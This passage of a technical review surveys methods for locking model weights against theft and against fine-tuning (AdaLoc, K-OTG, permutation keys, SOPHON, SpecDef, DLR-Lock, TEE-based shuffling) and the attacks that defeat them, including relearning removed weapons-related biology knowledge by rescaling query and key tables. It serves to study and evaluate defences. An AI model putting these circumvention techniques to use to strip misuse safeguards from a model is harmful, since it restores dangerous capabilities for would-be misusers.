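2. For (2, 1, 0, 1), the correct output is 1.4 and the locked one is 0.4. The missing part is 1, so a + b = 1.
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = 3, and then b = −2.

With only the first example, the thief might choose a = 2 and b = 0. These values reproduce 3.9 exactly but give 2.4 instead of 1.4 for the second input.

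A real thief is closer to the second situation. The missing weights lie in every layer, and a labelled picture gives only the right final answer. ResNet-152, one of the classifiers Wang and colleagues used, has about 60 million weights, so the key holds about three million values. A CIFAR-100 label contains at most 6.6 bits, so 10,000 labels contain at most about 8 kilobytes, far too little to determine three million values. The thief has to find other values that work, which is what fine-tuning does.

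With the key, ResNet-152 scored 88.88% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.35% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Without the key it scored 1.02%, no better than guessing. Results on text varied more. BERT, an older language model, fell from 87.2% to 25.3% on a news test with four labels when Wang and colleagues removed the key. But on a tweet sentiment test, the language model DeBERTa scored 66.2% with AdaLoc and 74.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

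AdaLoc's main purpose is to keep the lock working when the owner updates the model. In earlier designs, training a locked model on new data also makes it work without the key. After an update from handwritten digits to CIFAR-10, a model locked with NNSplitter scored 93.4% without its key. AdaLoc trains only the values in the key, so the updated model still scored 10% without it. The owner then sends customers a new key instead of a new model. At two bytes per value, the key is about six megabytes for ResNet-152 and would be 700 megabytes for a language model with seven billion weights.

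Wang and colleagues also tested a thief who fine-tunes the locked model on 20% of the training data. The thief's best accuracy was 26.6% on CIFAR-10, 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. These low results probably reflect a weak attack more than a strong lock. In MaungMaung and Kiya's tests, a thief who also had a fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 87% against a different lock. Someone with 10,000 labelled pictures could almost certainly beat 26.6% by training a new classifier without the stolen weights.

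A better attack starts from the public model that the locked model was built from. Wang and colleagues built their image classifiers from public models trained on ImageNet. If the owner then trains only the key, the other 95% of the file still consists of public weights. A thief can replace the zeros with weights from the public model, but that only restores the public model, much as a theft from TEESlice does. The lock then protects what the owner's training added, though the thief may still get a good copy by fine-tuning the public model. Wang and colleagues do not consider attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the protected weights. They also did not run distillation or pruning attacks, which they say the analysis of their earlier lock, CoreLocker, covers.

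### Scrambling the last hidden state

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines a password with a secret operation inside the model. The operation shuffles the hidden state, the list of numbers that a language model passes to its output layer, then flips some signs and applies a few reflections. For example, (3, 1, −2) might become (1, 3, 2) after one swap and one sign flip. The output layer is built for the original list, so it produces nonsense from the scrambled one. None of these steps loses information, so a program that has the secret operation can reverse it exactly.

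Each of three roles (general, code and maths) has its own key, an ordinary piece of text as short as a password. The server derives a fresh scramble for every request from its own secret and a random number, so nobody has to store a table. Khan also fine-tuned the models to print a block marker when the key is missing. In normal service, the server handles a missing key by returning the marker without running the model.

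He tested the method on Llama 3.2 with three billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, using about 20 examples per task. Without a key, both models scored zero on summaries and school maths. With the key, Llama solved 67% of the maths problems, compared with 94% for the original model, a difference of about five problems. Qwen solved 40%, compared with 35% for its original. The right key unlocked its role in at least 91% of cases, and a wrong key did so in at most 10%. The scrambling slowed both models by about 40%.

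None of the evaluation's six parts tests an attack on stolen weights. The scramble is a step in the serving software, so a thief with the files can run the model without it. Only the password training then remains, and Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked that kind of model with a handful of examples. The thief could also delete the small tables that Khan's fine-tuning added and use the original Llama or Qwen, which anyone can download. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass the scrambling step and describes the result as practical access control. It suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and wants to give customers different rights.

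### One file, two arrangements

El Feghali and colleagues, at Mila and McGill University in Montreal, propose a key that rearranges a model's weights without changing their values. Their tiered language models work normally as published, and applying the key to the same file produces a model with extra abilities. An owner could publish a harmless general model and give the key only to certain users, such as approved virologists.

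The key is a list of swaps. Some exchange a neuron in one layer with a neuron in another, along with all the weights leading into and out of each. Others do the same with attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate each fragment of text to earlier ones. The swaps can move about 5% of the weights.

The number of possible keys for N units and k swaps is

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!)

Two swaps among six neurons can be chosen in 45 ways, since there are 15 ways to choose the four neurons involved and three ways to pair them. For a model of 180 million weights, El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the shortest possible key takes 5.85 kilobytes, or about 48,000 bits, which is far too long to guess. For 650 million weights, it takes 12.71 kilobytes.

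Swapping weights in a finished model just damages it. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the weights of Qwen3-8B at random, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Both arrangements therefore have to be part of the training from the start:

1. During pretraining, the program runs the model in the public arrangement and in the keyed one. The movable weights learn only from the keyed runs, and all other weights learn from both. The public model thus learns not to depend on the movable weights.
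2. The owner then freezes everything except the movable weights and fine-tunes them on private data in the keyed arrangement. The loss is the error on the private data plus 0.1 times a penalty that grows if the public model's predictions drift.

A keyed run in every twentieth step is enough and adds about 5% to the computation. In a separate comparison, the 180-million-weight model needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality on public text.

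The private training produced these results:

| Private training | Model size (weights) | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | 100% recalled exactly | 0% |
| Following instructions (share of comparisons won) | 650 million | over 85% | about 15% |
| Spanish text | 650 million | error falls steadily | no improvement |

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks. In the first, the thief has half of the biographies and fine-tunes the public model on them. After 100 passes, the thief's model reproduced all the facts in that half and none in the other. Two models with no earlier training on the biographies got the same results, so the hidden facts gave the thief no advantage.

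They contrast this with password-locked models, where a little private data breaks the lock. The comparison is uneven because Greenblatt and colleagues recovered skills, and a good solution to one problem shows a model what kind of answer to give to the next. The invented biographies have no such pattern, since one person's salary can't be inferred from another's. A fairer test would run the same attack on a skill that the keyed model has and the public one lacks.

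In the second attack, the thief knows part of the key. Recall stayed near zero with up to 90% of the swaps and then rose steeply, so accuracy on the biographies gives a thief almost no guidance in finding the rest of the key. But the keyed model also works on ordinary English, so a thief without any private data can test a guessed key by checking whether the model is fluent. It's unclear whether this check would detect a partly correct key, especially since the public arrangement is fluent too. El Feghali and colleagues say they have not yet tested a structured search for the swaps, and they offer no proof of security.

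The third attack uses the size of the weights. After the private fine-tuning, the movable neurons tend to have smaller weights than the rest. An attacker who knows how many movable neurons there are and picks that many with the smallest weights correctly identifies about 54% of them. This doesn't reveal which neuron swaps with which, but it greatly reduces the number of combinations to search.

### Hiding an ability or leaving it out

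A password and a list of swaps are both tiny next to the model they lock, because the file already contains everything else. An owner can also train the private ability into a separate set of weights and publish only the rest. For a model of 180 million weights, about 360 megabytes, the secrets compare as follows:

| What the owner withholds | Size | Where the ability is |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues' usual password | 49 bytes | In the published file |
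| A list of swaps | 5.85 kilobytes | In the published file |
| A LoRA adapter (small added tables) trained on the private data | 3 megabytes | In the adapter |
| AdaLoc's key, if the owner trains only the key | 18 megabytes | In the key |

The size of the secret matters less than what a thief has to teach the model. A few examples may be enough to bring out an ability that is still in the weights, but teaching a missing ability from the beginning takes roughly as much data and computation as the owner used.

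Leaving an ability out of a model protects it only if the ability is hard to learn. El Feghali and colleagues taught their keyed model to follow instructions in about 500 steps using Alpaca, a public dataset that a thief can also download. Invented biographies, by contrast, cannot be reconstructed with any amount of computing if they appear nowhere else. An ability that is present but hidden can also be impossible to recover, for instance in properly encrypted weights. The practical test for any lock is therefore whether the locked model learns the ability from fewer examples than a model that never had it.

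El Feghali and colleagues prefer to keep everything in one file. They argue that withheld weights defeat the purpose of open publication, are hard to distribute securely to many groups of users, and make the model harder to run. The size of the withheld part seems a minor obstacle, since anyone able to run a model of 100 billion weights can also download a comparable adapter for it, which by their figures takes 1.9 gigabytes, about 1% of the model.

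The harder problem is that the owner has to separate the ability before training it. AdapterSwap (2024) gives each field of knowledge its own adapter, and FlexOlmo (2025) builds a model from modules that different parties train independently and can later leave out. Neither approach helps when an ability came from general pretraining, as programming did in DeepSeek's model. Training such a model to forget the ability is not reliable either. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which unusual prompts brought back abilities that developers had tried to remove. The owner therefore has to hide the ability well or make it hard to uncover by fine-tuning.

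## 2024 to 2026: weights made costly to fine-tune

Fine-tuning opened many of the locks described so far, so from 2024 several groups tried to make fine-tuning itself slow or expensive.

Their models run normally for anyone who has the file, and the lock limits only what they can adapt the model to do. It suits an owner who publishes a model and worries about misuse, but it doesn't help a company that wants stolen copies to stop working.

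### Training against a simulated thief

Deng, Pang and colleagues proposed a lock against fine-tuning in *SOPHON* (April 2024). The owner starts with a finished model and names a restricted task, such as generating faces. Fine-tuning the model for that task should take at least as much effort as training a new one, so that a thief gains nothing by starting from the protected weights.

No formula predicts how well a model will learn a task, so the owner's program tries it out:

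1. It copies the model and picks a way to fine-tune the copy. The choices include the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and whether to replace the last layer with a fresh one.
2. It fine-tunes the copy on restricted data for 50 steps and measures the errors on other restricted data after every step.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that a copy would learn less over those 50 steps.
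4. It trains the original on its approved task to repair the damage.

The program repeats this 800 times. An exact version of step 3 would trace the influence of the original weights through all 50 steps, but Deng and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation.

Step 3 deliberately increases the network's errors, which can make training diverge. The ordinary loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Its gradient with respect to that label's score has size 1 − p, which is still 0.99 when p is 1%. Deng and colleagues instead use −log(1 − p), whose gradient has size p, or 0.01 in this case, so it shrinks as the network gets worse. For image generators, they train the model to output zeros on restricted pictures.

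They tested seven restricted tasks, six architectures, three ways of fine-tuning and five optimisers (the rules that turn measured errors into weight changes). In the main test, a classifier of 54 million weights had learned ten easy categories of photographs, and the restricted task was CIFAR-10. These were the CIFAR-10 accuracies after 20 passes over the data:

| Starting point | Retrain all weights | New last layer, retrain all | New last layer, retrain only that |
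|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 62.7% | – | – |
| Unlocked classifier | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| Original non-transferable lock | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

SOPHON lowered the classifier's accuracy on its approved task by 3.4 points, to 96.2%. After fine-tuning on five restricted classification tasks, the locked model's accuracy was between 8.8% and 19.6%, close to guessing. Deng and colleagues also locked an image generator against faces. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, it was still worse at faces than a generator they trained from scratch.

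These results support the claim that fine-tuning takes as much effort as training from scratch, but they depend on the optimiser. The default attack used Momentum, which applies one learning rate to every weight. Adam and Adadelta adjust the step for each weight separately. With them, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, and when Deng and colleagues continued for 30 more, Adadelta reached 78.8% and Adam 75.6%. Both beat training from scratch, by 10 to 13 points, although by their count this took about ten times as many passes. Another optimiser, Adagrad, averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points, so probably only some runs escaped the lock.

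A thief who tries several optimisers and trains for longer therefore gets a better classifier than one who starts without the stolen weights. Ten times the effort is also a small obstacle for a model with only 54 million weights.

Hong and colleagues included SOPHON in their 2025 benchmark, NTLBench, and it did worse there. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the locked classifier scored 69.5% on approved data, compared with 88.2% for an unlocked one. Its accuracy on unapproved data was 24.8% before any attack. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10% of the unapproved training set raised that accuracy to 72.9%, the highest figure this type of attack reached against any of the five locks. Ordinary fine-tuning on approved data alone raised it to as much as 38.1%, and TransNTL raised it to 60.1%.

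The benchmark used a smaller classifier than Deng and colleagues' main test, and the large loss on approved data suggests that SOPHON did not train well in that setting. Hong and colleagues also criticize SOPHON for needing an extremely high number of training passes, and say it may still fail against kinds of fine-tuning not seen in its training.

### How quickly language models relearn

Developers of language models had meanwhile tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models. Rosati and colleagues tested how long the removal lasts. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, and the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Guessing scores about 25%. Each cell gives the number of fine-tuning steps and the accuracy at the end:

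| Method | Before the attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps, 60.7% | 33 steps, 63.5% | 20 steps, 67.1% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 steps, 55.8% | 40 steps, 62.5% | 23 steps, 65.1% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 steps, 46.8% | 40 steps, 62.9% | 33 steps, 65.0% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 steps, 50.6% | 66 steps, 61.3% | 46 steps, 63.1% |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 510 steps, 44.4% | 223 steps, 57.4% | 50 steps, 62.4% |
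| TAR | 29.0% | 510 steps, 30.7% | 126 steps, 60.9% | 66 steps, 61.8% |

The 510-step figure looks like the length of the whole run, since those attacks had still not reached 60%. TAR, which trains against simulated attacks much as SOPHON does, breaks in 126 steps at a learning rate five times as high as in the first column, where it seems almost unbreakable. Any test of resistance to fine-tuning therefore has to search for the attacker's best settings, as a thief will.

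### Large singular values and tiny steps

Rosati and colleagues looked for a more principled way to slow training and considered three options. The first is to trap the model at a setting of the weights that training cannot leave, which is how Deng and colleagues describe SOPHON. Rosati and colleagues object that such traps are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and easy to leave with some random noise. The second is to move the weights far from any useful setting, but a pretrained model starts close to good settings for most tasks. They chose the third, increasing the curvature of the loss.

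Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. If it is high, a large step overshoots the best value and increases the loss, so the learning rate has to be small. The safe learning rate is roughly one divided by the highest curvature in the network. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the highest curvature that grows with the largest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the strength of the matrix's strongest component. If an owner inflates that singular value, anyone fine-tuning the model has to use tiny steps for all of its weights.

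Their method, SpecDef, inflates the largest singular values of a few matrices and inserts an extra matrix beside each one that cancels the effect. An invented network with two matrices shows how this works. The first matrix multiplies its two input numbers by 2 and 1, which are also its singular values. The second leaves both numbers unchanged. The owner multiplies the first singular value by 1,000 and lets the second matrix divide by 1,000:

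| | Original | After SpecDef |
|---|---|---|
| First matrix multiplies by | 2 and 1 | 2,000 and 1 |
| Second matrix multiplies by | 1 and 1 | 0.001 and 1 |
| Output for the input (3, 4) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Change in the first output if the second matrix's first entry rises by 0.001 | 0.006 | 6 |
| Safe learning rate | 1/36 | 1/36,000,000 |

The last row assumes the loss is half the squared error. The curvature for an entry of the second matrix is therefore the square of its input, which is 6² = 36 before the change and 6,000² = 36 million after it.

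SpecDef also slows the training of entries that the owner never changed. The second entry of the second matrix receives the number 4 in both versions, so its curvature is 16. At the original learning rate, each step removes 16/36, or 44%, of that entry's error, and two steps are enough to halve it. After SpecDef, each step removes 0.00004%, and halving the error takes about 1.6 million steps. With a large enough multiplier, the updates become too small to have any numerical effect.

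SpecDef needs no training. Rosati and colleagues report that it takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights.

### Undoing the scaling

In the example, a thief can recover the original matrix by multiplying the two matrices together. The product multiplies by 2 and 1, as before, and the factor of 1,000 is gone. Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit for a broad class of methods, including SpecDef, that slow training by controlling its rate of convergence. An attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast training with at most a linear increase in model size.

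To reverse the owner's technique, the thief rewrites the weights so that no singular value is extreme, adding layers where needed to keep the model's answers the same. A model twice the size takes roughly twice as much compute to train, far less than the millionfold increase in the example. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend their method only against accidental misuse or people who don't look for the lock. They write that stopping a determined attacker will require a method that doesn't rely on controlling the convergence rate.

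How hard the weights are to fine-tune also depends on the thief's optimiser. Sakamoto and colleagues took two 64 by 64 weight matrices, divided one by 100 and multiplied the other by 100. They prove that this makes the ratio between the highest and lowest curvature at least a constant times 100⁴. Plain gradient descent then diverged at two of three learning rates and stalled at the third. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, converged at all three, though more slowly than without the scaling. Rosati and colleagues argue that even optimisers that account for curvature cannot avoid the problem entirely.

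### A model that is cheap to run and expensive to train

Sakamoto and colleagues also tried to find a lock by training a small network for handwritten digits. The training was meant to preserve the network's answers while moving its weights far from their original values or raising its curvature. They tried 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, but no run made either change while preserving the answers. Solutions exist, such as the scaling trick, but training did not find them. An owner who searches for a lock this way relies on training, the method the lock is supposed to defeat.

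DLR-Lock, published in May 2026, changes the architecture instead. It relies on the fact that training a network takes more memory or computation than running it. When a network runs, each layer needs only the output of the layer before, so the computer can discard everything earlier. Correcting a layer during training also requires that layer's input, so the computer must store the intermediate results of every layer or compute them again.

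In every block of a language model, DLR-Lock replaces the feed-forward part with a long chain of thin layers. Each thin layer computes

h_next = h + α × U σ(V norm(h))

Here h is a list of d numbers, norm rescales it to a standard size, V compresses it to r numbers, σ is a simple fixed function, U expands the result back to d numbers, and α is a single adjustable number. The rank r is much smaller than d.

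In Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, d is 1,024, and the original feed-forward part expands a list of d numbers to 3,072, using about 9.4 million weights. With r = 32, a thin layer has about 65,500 weights, so 141 of them fit within the same total. Running the model also takes the same amount of arithmetic. But ordinary training stores about three lists of 1,024 numbers for every thin layer, or some 440,000 numbers per block for each token, compared with a small multiple of 3,072 for the original block.

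The bound on the locking factor κ follows from this count. Write D for the expanded size, here 3,072, and L for the number of thin layers:

1. Equal numbers of weights require L ≈ 3D / 2r.
2. Stored numbers grow from about D to about d × L ≈ 1.5 × d × D / r, up to constants. That is a factor of about 1.5 × d/r.
3. A GPU with fixed memory can then process only a correspondingly smaller batch at once. If its speed falls in proportion, the cost in GPU-hours rises by the same factor.

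Sakamoto and colleagues write the result as κ = Ω(d/r), meaning that κ grows at least in proportion to d/r, which is 32 for Qwen3-0.6B. The bound assumes that stored feed-forward results fill most of the memory, that the locked model needs no fewer examples than the original, and that the thief stores everything. The last assumption is weak because a thief can keep a few results and recompute the rest when needed, a standard technique called gradient checkpointing. Checkpointing raises the arithmetic per training step by about a third, and the bound does not apply to a thief who uses it.

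### What the owner and the users pay

The owner makes the chains by distillation. Each chain is first trained separately for 500,000 steps to imitate the block it replaces. The owner then trains all the chains together for another 100,000 steps so that the whole model imitates the original's predictions. For Qwen3-0.6B this takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The copy is imperfect, and the loss is largest for the most capable model. The table shows MMLU, the test of academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text:

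| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | HellaSwag before | HellaSwag after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3% | 36.8% | 47.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% | 48.5% | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% | 58.1% | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| Sakamoto and colleagues' own 8B model | 24.7% | 24.4% | 46.1% | 44.7% |

On MMLU the locked Qwen3-8B is barely better than an unlocked Qwen3-1.7B, a loss few owners would accept. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the loss to not having Alibaba's training data and not increasing the distillation budget for the larger model. More distillation does help, since the locked Qwen3-0.6B predicted encyclopaedia text as well as the original after 300,000 joint steps instead of 100,000.

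They also trained three models of their own and locked them on the same data, which reduced accuracy by at most 2.9 points on any test. But those models are weak and score at chance on MMLU before locking, so the results cannot show whether a locked model keeps detailed knowledge.

Inference stays fast only under some conditions, because the thin layers must run one after another, which wastes much of a GPU's capacity. With custom code by Sakamoto and colleagues, the locked Qwen3-8B took 1.21 times as long as the original to read a prompt of 32,768 tokens, 3.46 times as long for 1,024 tokens, and 5.91 times as long for 128. Writing an answer may slow down more unless the server handles many users together, because the model adds one token at a time for each user. A shorter chain of 35 layers cut the ratio at 1,024 tokens to 1.24 when the GPU handled 32 such prompts at once.

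### What the thief pays

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3 models on encyclopaedia text. The locked Qwen3-0.6B stopped improving at a higher loss than the unlocked version. It also needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its final loss as the unlocked version needed to reach the same loss. At the highest learning rate, the locked model's training diverged. For Qwen3-1.7B, the locked version needed 10 times as many tokens, and the instability mostly disappeared.

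The gap in computing time was 109 times for the smaller model and 189 times for the larger. Sakamoto and colleagues call these upper bounds because they ran both versions without compiling the code, which slows the long chain more. For Qwen3-0.6B, one training step took 24 times as long as the original's without compilation and 5.3 times as long with it. Multiplying 5.3 by the 4.8 for extra tokens gives about 25, a more realistic figure for a thief who compiles the code. Their lower bound, which counts only arithmetic, is 6.4.

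The lock holds less well on other material. These are the ratios between the locked and unlocked versions of their own model with eight billion weights, without compilation:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia text | 2.4× | 40× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.6× | 28× |
| Program code | 1.6× | 27× |
| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails) | 1.9× | 17× |
| Instructions (Alpaca) | 1.5× | 16.5× |
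| Positive or negative reviews (SST-2) | 0.9× | 15× |

For the unsafe answers and the instructions, the time column compares when each version did best, and the token column compares how soon each reached the locked version's best loss. On program code, the locked model's final loss was not worse than the original's by more than the variation between runs. Both versions needed about the same number of steps to learn to sort reviews. For a thief with an easy task or a small change to make, the lock does little beyond slowing each step.

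The results on unsafe answers come closest to the misuse that worries publishers. Sakamoto and colleagues measured how well each version predicted unsafe answers, but did not check whether the fine-tuned models wrote harmful text.

### Five attacks on DLR-Lock

A thief who knows the design can do better than ordinary fine-tuning, and Sakamoto and colleagues tried several routes on Qwen3-0.6B.

Gradient checkpointing is the easiest workaround, and the paper's main results already include it. Without it, the locked model ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU. With it, training used 31.8 gigabytes, less than the 37.6 gigabytes the unlocked model needed without checkpointing. The growth in memory, which gives the lock its theoretical bound, therefore doesn't stop anyone who knows this standard technique, and the only remaining obstacle is the extra training time.

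Freezing the chains and training only the rest of the model does not help much either, because the error signal must still pass back through every thin layer. The rescaling in each layer depends on its input, so training must store or recompute that input. Sakamoto and colleagues tested a version of this attack with LoRA, adding small trainable tables to the attention parts. The best loss was 2.638, compared with 2.499 for retraining the whole locked model and 2.337 for the unlocked one. The attack ran faster than retraining the whole locked model but far slower than fine-tuning the original.

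A thief could also keep the learning rate constant, in case a schedule that gradually shrinks the steps was holding the locked model back. This barely changed the gap in loss, which was 0.16 and 0.14 at the two usable rates, compared with 0.17 and 0.16 with the schedule. It also made the locked model unstable at a rate that had worked with the schedule.

In the most serious attack, the thief reverses the owner's procedure by copying everything except the chains and training ordinary feed-forward blocks to imitate them. This produces a model without the lock. The run that reached the best range of results with the fewest operations took 7.5 × 10¹⁸, slightly more than the owner used for locking. That is about 50 times as many as a normal fine-tuning run and about a fifth of what efficient pretraining of a model this size would take. The results were still improving when Sakamoto and colleagues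 stopped, so a complete recovery would take more.

Recovery is not worthwhile for a single task, but its cost arises only once. It becomes cheaper overall from the third task onwards if fine-tuning the locked model costs 25 times the normal price, and from the tenth if it costs 6.4 times the normal price.

Sakamoto and colleagues argue that recovery is less efficient for a thief who lacks the owner's training text. The measured difference was modest. After the same large amount of computing, a thief with the original text reached a perplexity of 15.20, and one with cleaned public web text reached 15.70 (lower perplexity means better text prediction). Sakamoto and colleagues did not report how well a recovered model then learns new tasks, and they did not test a thief who replaces only some of the chains.

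Recovering the small model takes only about five GPU-hours at the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier for Kimi K2.5, not counting the time to run the locked model for its answers. For a large model, a fifth of the pretraining compute would be a real obstacle, but nobody has measured whether recovery takes the same share at that size.

In one experiment, Sakamoto and colleagues locked a model with chains of 2 to 142 layers, and once with a single wide layer. All eight versions stopped improving at about the same loss, above the unlocked model's. Depth makes each training step slower, but it does not explain why the locked model learns less well. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute that to the mismatch between the new parts and the old model. If they are right, an owner could choose a short chain that runs fast and keep part of the protection. If the cause is instead damage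 from distillation, better distillation might remove the resistance to fine-tuning along with the quality loss.

DLR-Lock's designers ran all these tests, and no fine-tuning test used a model with more than eight billion weights. SOPHON also looked strong in its designers' first results.

### Removing the knowledge first

An owner could avoid the problem by never teaching a model the dangerous material. The Deep Ignorance project trained language models of 6.9 billion weights with and without biology texts that might help someone make weapons, and reported that the filtered model was slower to relearn the subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the absence of information alone cannot guarantee slow relearning.

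A model whose output contains no information about a task can still learn it quickly if the earlier layers keep what the task requires. Suppose those layers produce +1 for one type of input and −1 for another, and a final weight w multiplies that number. If w is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the type. With half the squared error as the loss, a single training step at learning rate 1 moves w to 1, and the model is always right. Rosati and colleagues prove a general version, in which a released model whose output contains no information about the task recovers in one step.

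They also showed that relearning speed can change while the model's answers stay the same. In a language model's attention layers, two tables called query and key produce numbers that the model multiplies together. If the owner or a thief multiplies the query table by 8 and divides the key table by 8, the products do not change, but a step of plain gradient descent has 64 times as much effect on the keys and 1/64 as much on the queries.

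Rosati and colleagues rescaled the Deep Ignorance models this way and fine-tuned each on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, three times per setting:

| Model | Query table multiplied by | Steps to 60% on training questions (median) | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
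| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Slowing the unfiltered model's learning made it look more resistant than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the dangerous texts. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance once an attacker chooses the scaling.

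That claim is somewhat stronger than their figures support. On new questions, which test knowledge instead of memory, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind, with a standard deviation of five points across its three runs. The attack also used plain gradient descent, and they note that other optimisers need a separate analysis.

The result also weakens the case for leaving an ability out of the published file. A thief with good training examples may teach the model the missing ability faster than expected, because its general knowledge remains. But the thief needs those examples, and Rosati and colleagues gave their attacker the questions and answers in all of these tests.

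## 2024 to early 2026: shuffled weights whose order is kept in a trusted chip

Locks against fine-tuning don't stop a stolen copy from working. To make the copy useless, designers returned to the trusted execution environment (TEE). Earlier TEE-based locks, mostly for image classifiers, had either exposed too many useful weights or made the slow TEE do much of the arithmetic. From 2024, several locks for language models tried to avoid both problems by giving the GPU almost all the weights in shuffled order and keeping the correct order inside the TEE. The GPU does nearly all the computation.

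### Shuffling a table of weights

A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights. Take the input (1, 2, 3) and this invented table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each column produces one output. The first is 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×0 = 7, and the other two are 8 and 5, so the layer passes on (7, 8, 5). Now the owner secretly rearranges the columns in the order third, first, second and releases this table:

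| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The same input now gives (5, 7, 8), which has the right numbers in the wrong order. A neuron in the next layer with weights (1, 0, −1) should compute 7 − 5 = 2, but it computes 5 − 8 = −3, which the ReLU function turns into zero. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer until the output is useless.

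The TEE knows the order, so it can recover (7, 8, 5) by moving the first number to third place, the second to first and the third to second. This requires copying numbers in memory but no arithmetic, as Zhou and colleagues point out. For a list of 4,096 numbers, the TEE moves 4,096 values, while the GPU does about 16.8 million multiplications.

The TEE isn't needed after every table, because the owner can put the next layer's weights in the same secret order as the shuffled data. The neuron's weights (1, 0, −1) become (−1, 1, 0), and for the shuffled data (5, 7, 8) the neuron computes −5 + 7 + 0 = 2, which is correct.

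### How shuffled data passes through a transformer

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, applied this to the transformer. The team, at Zhejiang University, gave each layer its own secret order. The data enters a layer already in that order and goes through these steps:

1. The attention part multiplies the data by three tables, called query, key and value. The owner has rearranged their rows to match, so the products are the same as in the original model.
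2. Attention combines the three products and multiplies the result by an output table. The owner has shuffled the columns of that table, so the result comes out in the layer's secret order.
3. The layer adds its incoming data to this result. Both lists are in the same order, so each number meets its proper partner.
4. Normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the spread, neither of which depends on the order. It then scales and shifts each position by stored numbers, which the owner has also rearranged.
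5. The feed-forward part multiplies the data by its first table, whose rows match the secret order, and applies ReLU. The list is now back in normal order.

In symbols, let π be the shuffle and πᵀ its reverse. The released file contains πᵀW instead of the table W, and the data arrives as xπ. The GPU computes

xπ × πᵀW = xW,

because a shuffle followed by its reverse changes nothing.

The lock depends on the second table of the feed-forward part. The owner puts that table's rows in the next layer's secret order, so the output of step 5 doesn't match them. At this point the GPU needs the TEE.

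### The random mask

If the TEE merely rearranged the data, the order would be easy to see. The GPU would hand over (1, 2, 3), get back (3, 1, 2), and know how each position had moved. The TEE therefore adds a random mask before it shuffles the list. Suppose the first table above is the layer's second feed-forward table, and the owner has put its rows in the order third, first, second:

1. The TEE draws the mask (10, 4, 7) and adds it to (1, 2, 3), which gives (11, 6, 10).
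2. It shuffles the result into (10, 11, 6) and sends this to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies by the released table and returns (29, 26, 32).
4. The TEE subtracts the effect of the mask, which is the mask multiplied by the original table, here (22, 18, 27). This leaves the correct output, (7, 8, 5).
5. The TEE adds the data that went around the feed-forward part, normalises the sum and puts it in the next layer's secret order.

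The mask works like those in Slalom and changes with every use, so the same input never looks the same twice. But in step 4 the TEE needs the effect of each mask, and calculating it takes a full multiplication by the table. Li and colleagues assume that the owner or the TEE has done this in advance and leave it out of the runtime overhead.

### What TransLinkGuard's tests covered

One version of Meta's LLaMA represents each position in the text with 4,096 numbers. These can be in 4,096! different orders, a number with 13,020 digits, and the thief would have to find the right order for nearly every layer. TransLinkGuard keeps the normal order going into the first layer and coming out of the last, so that the model can take in ordinary text and give ordinary answers. Its formulas therefore leave the first layer's query, key and value tables unshuffled.

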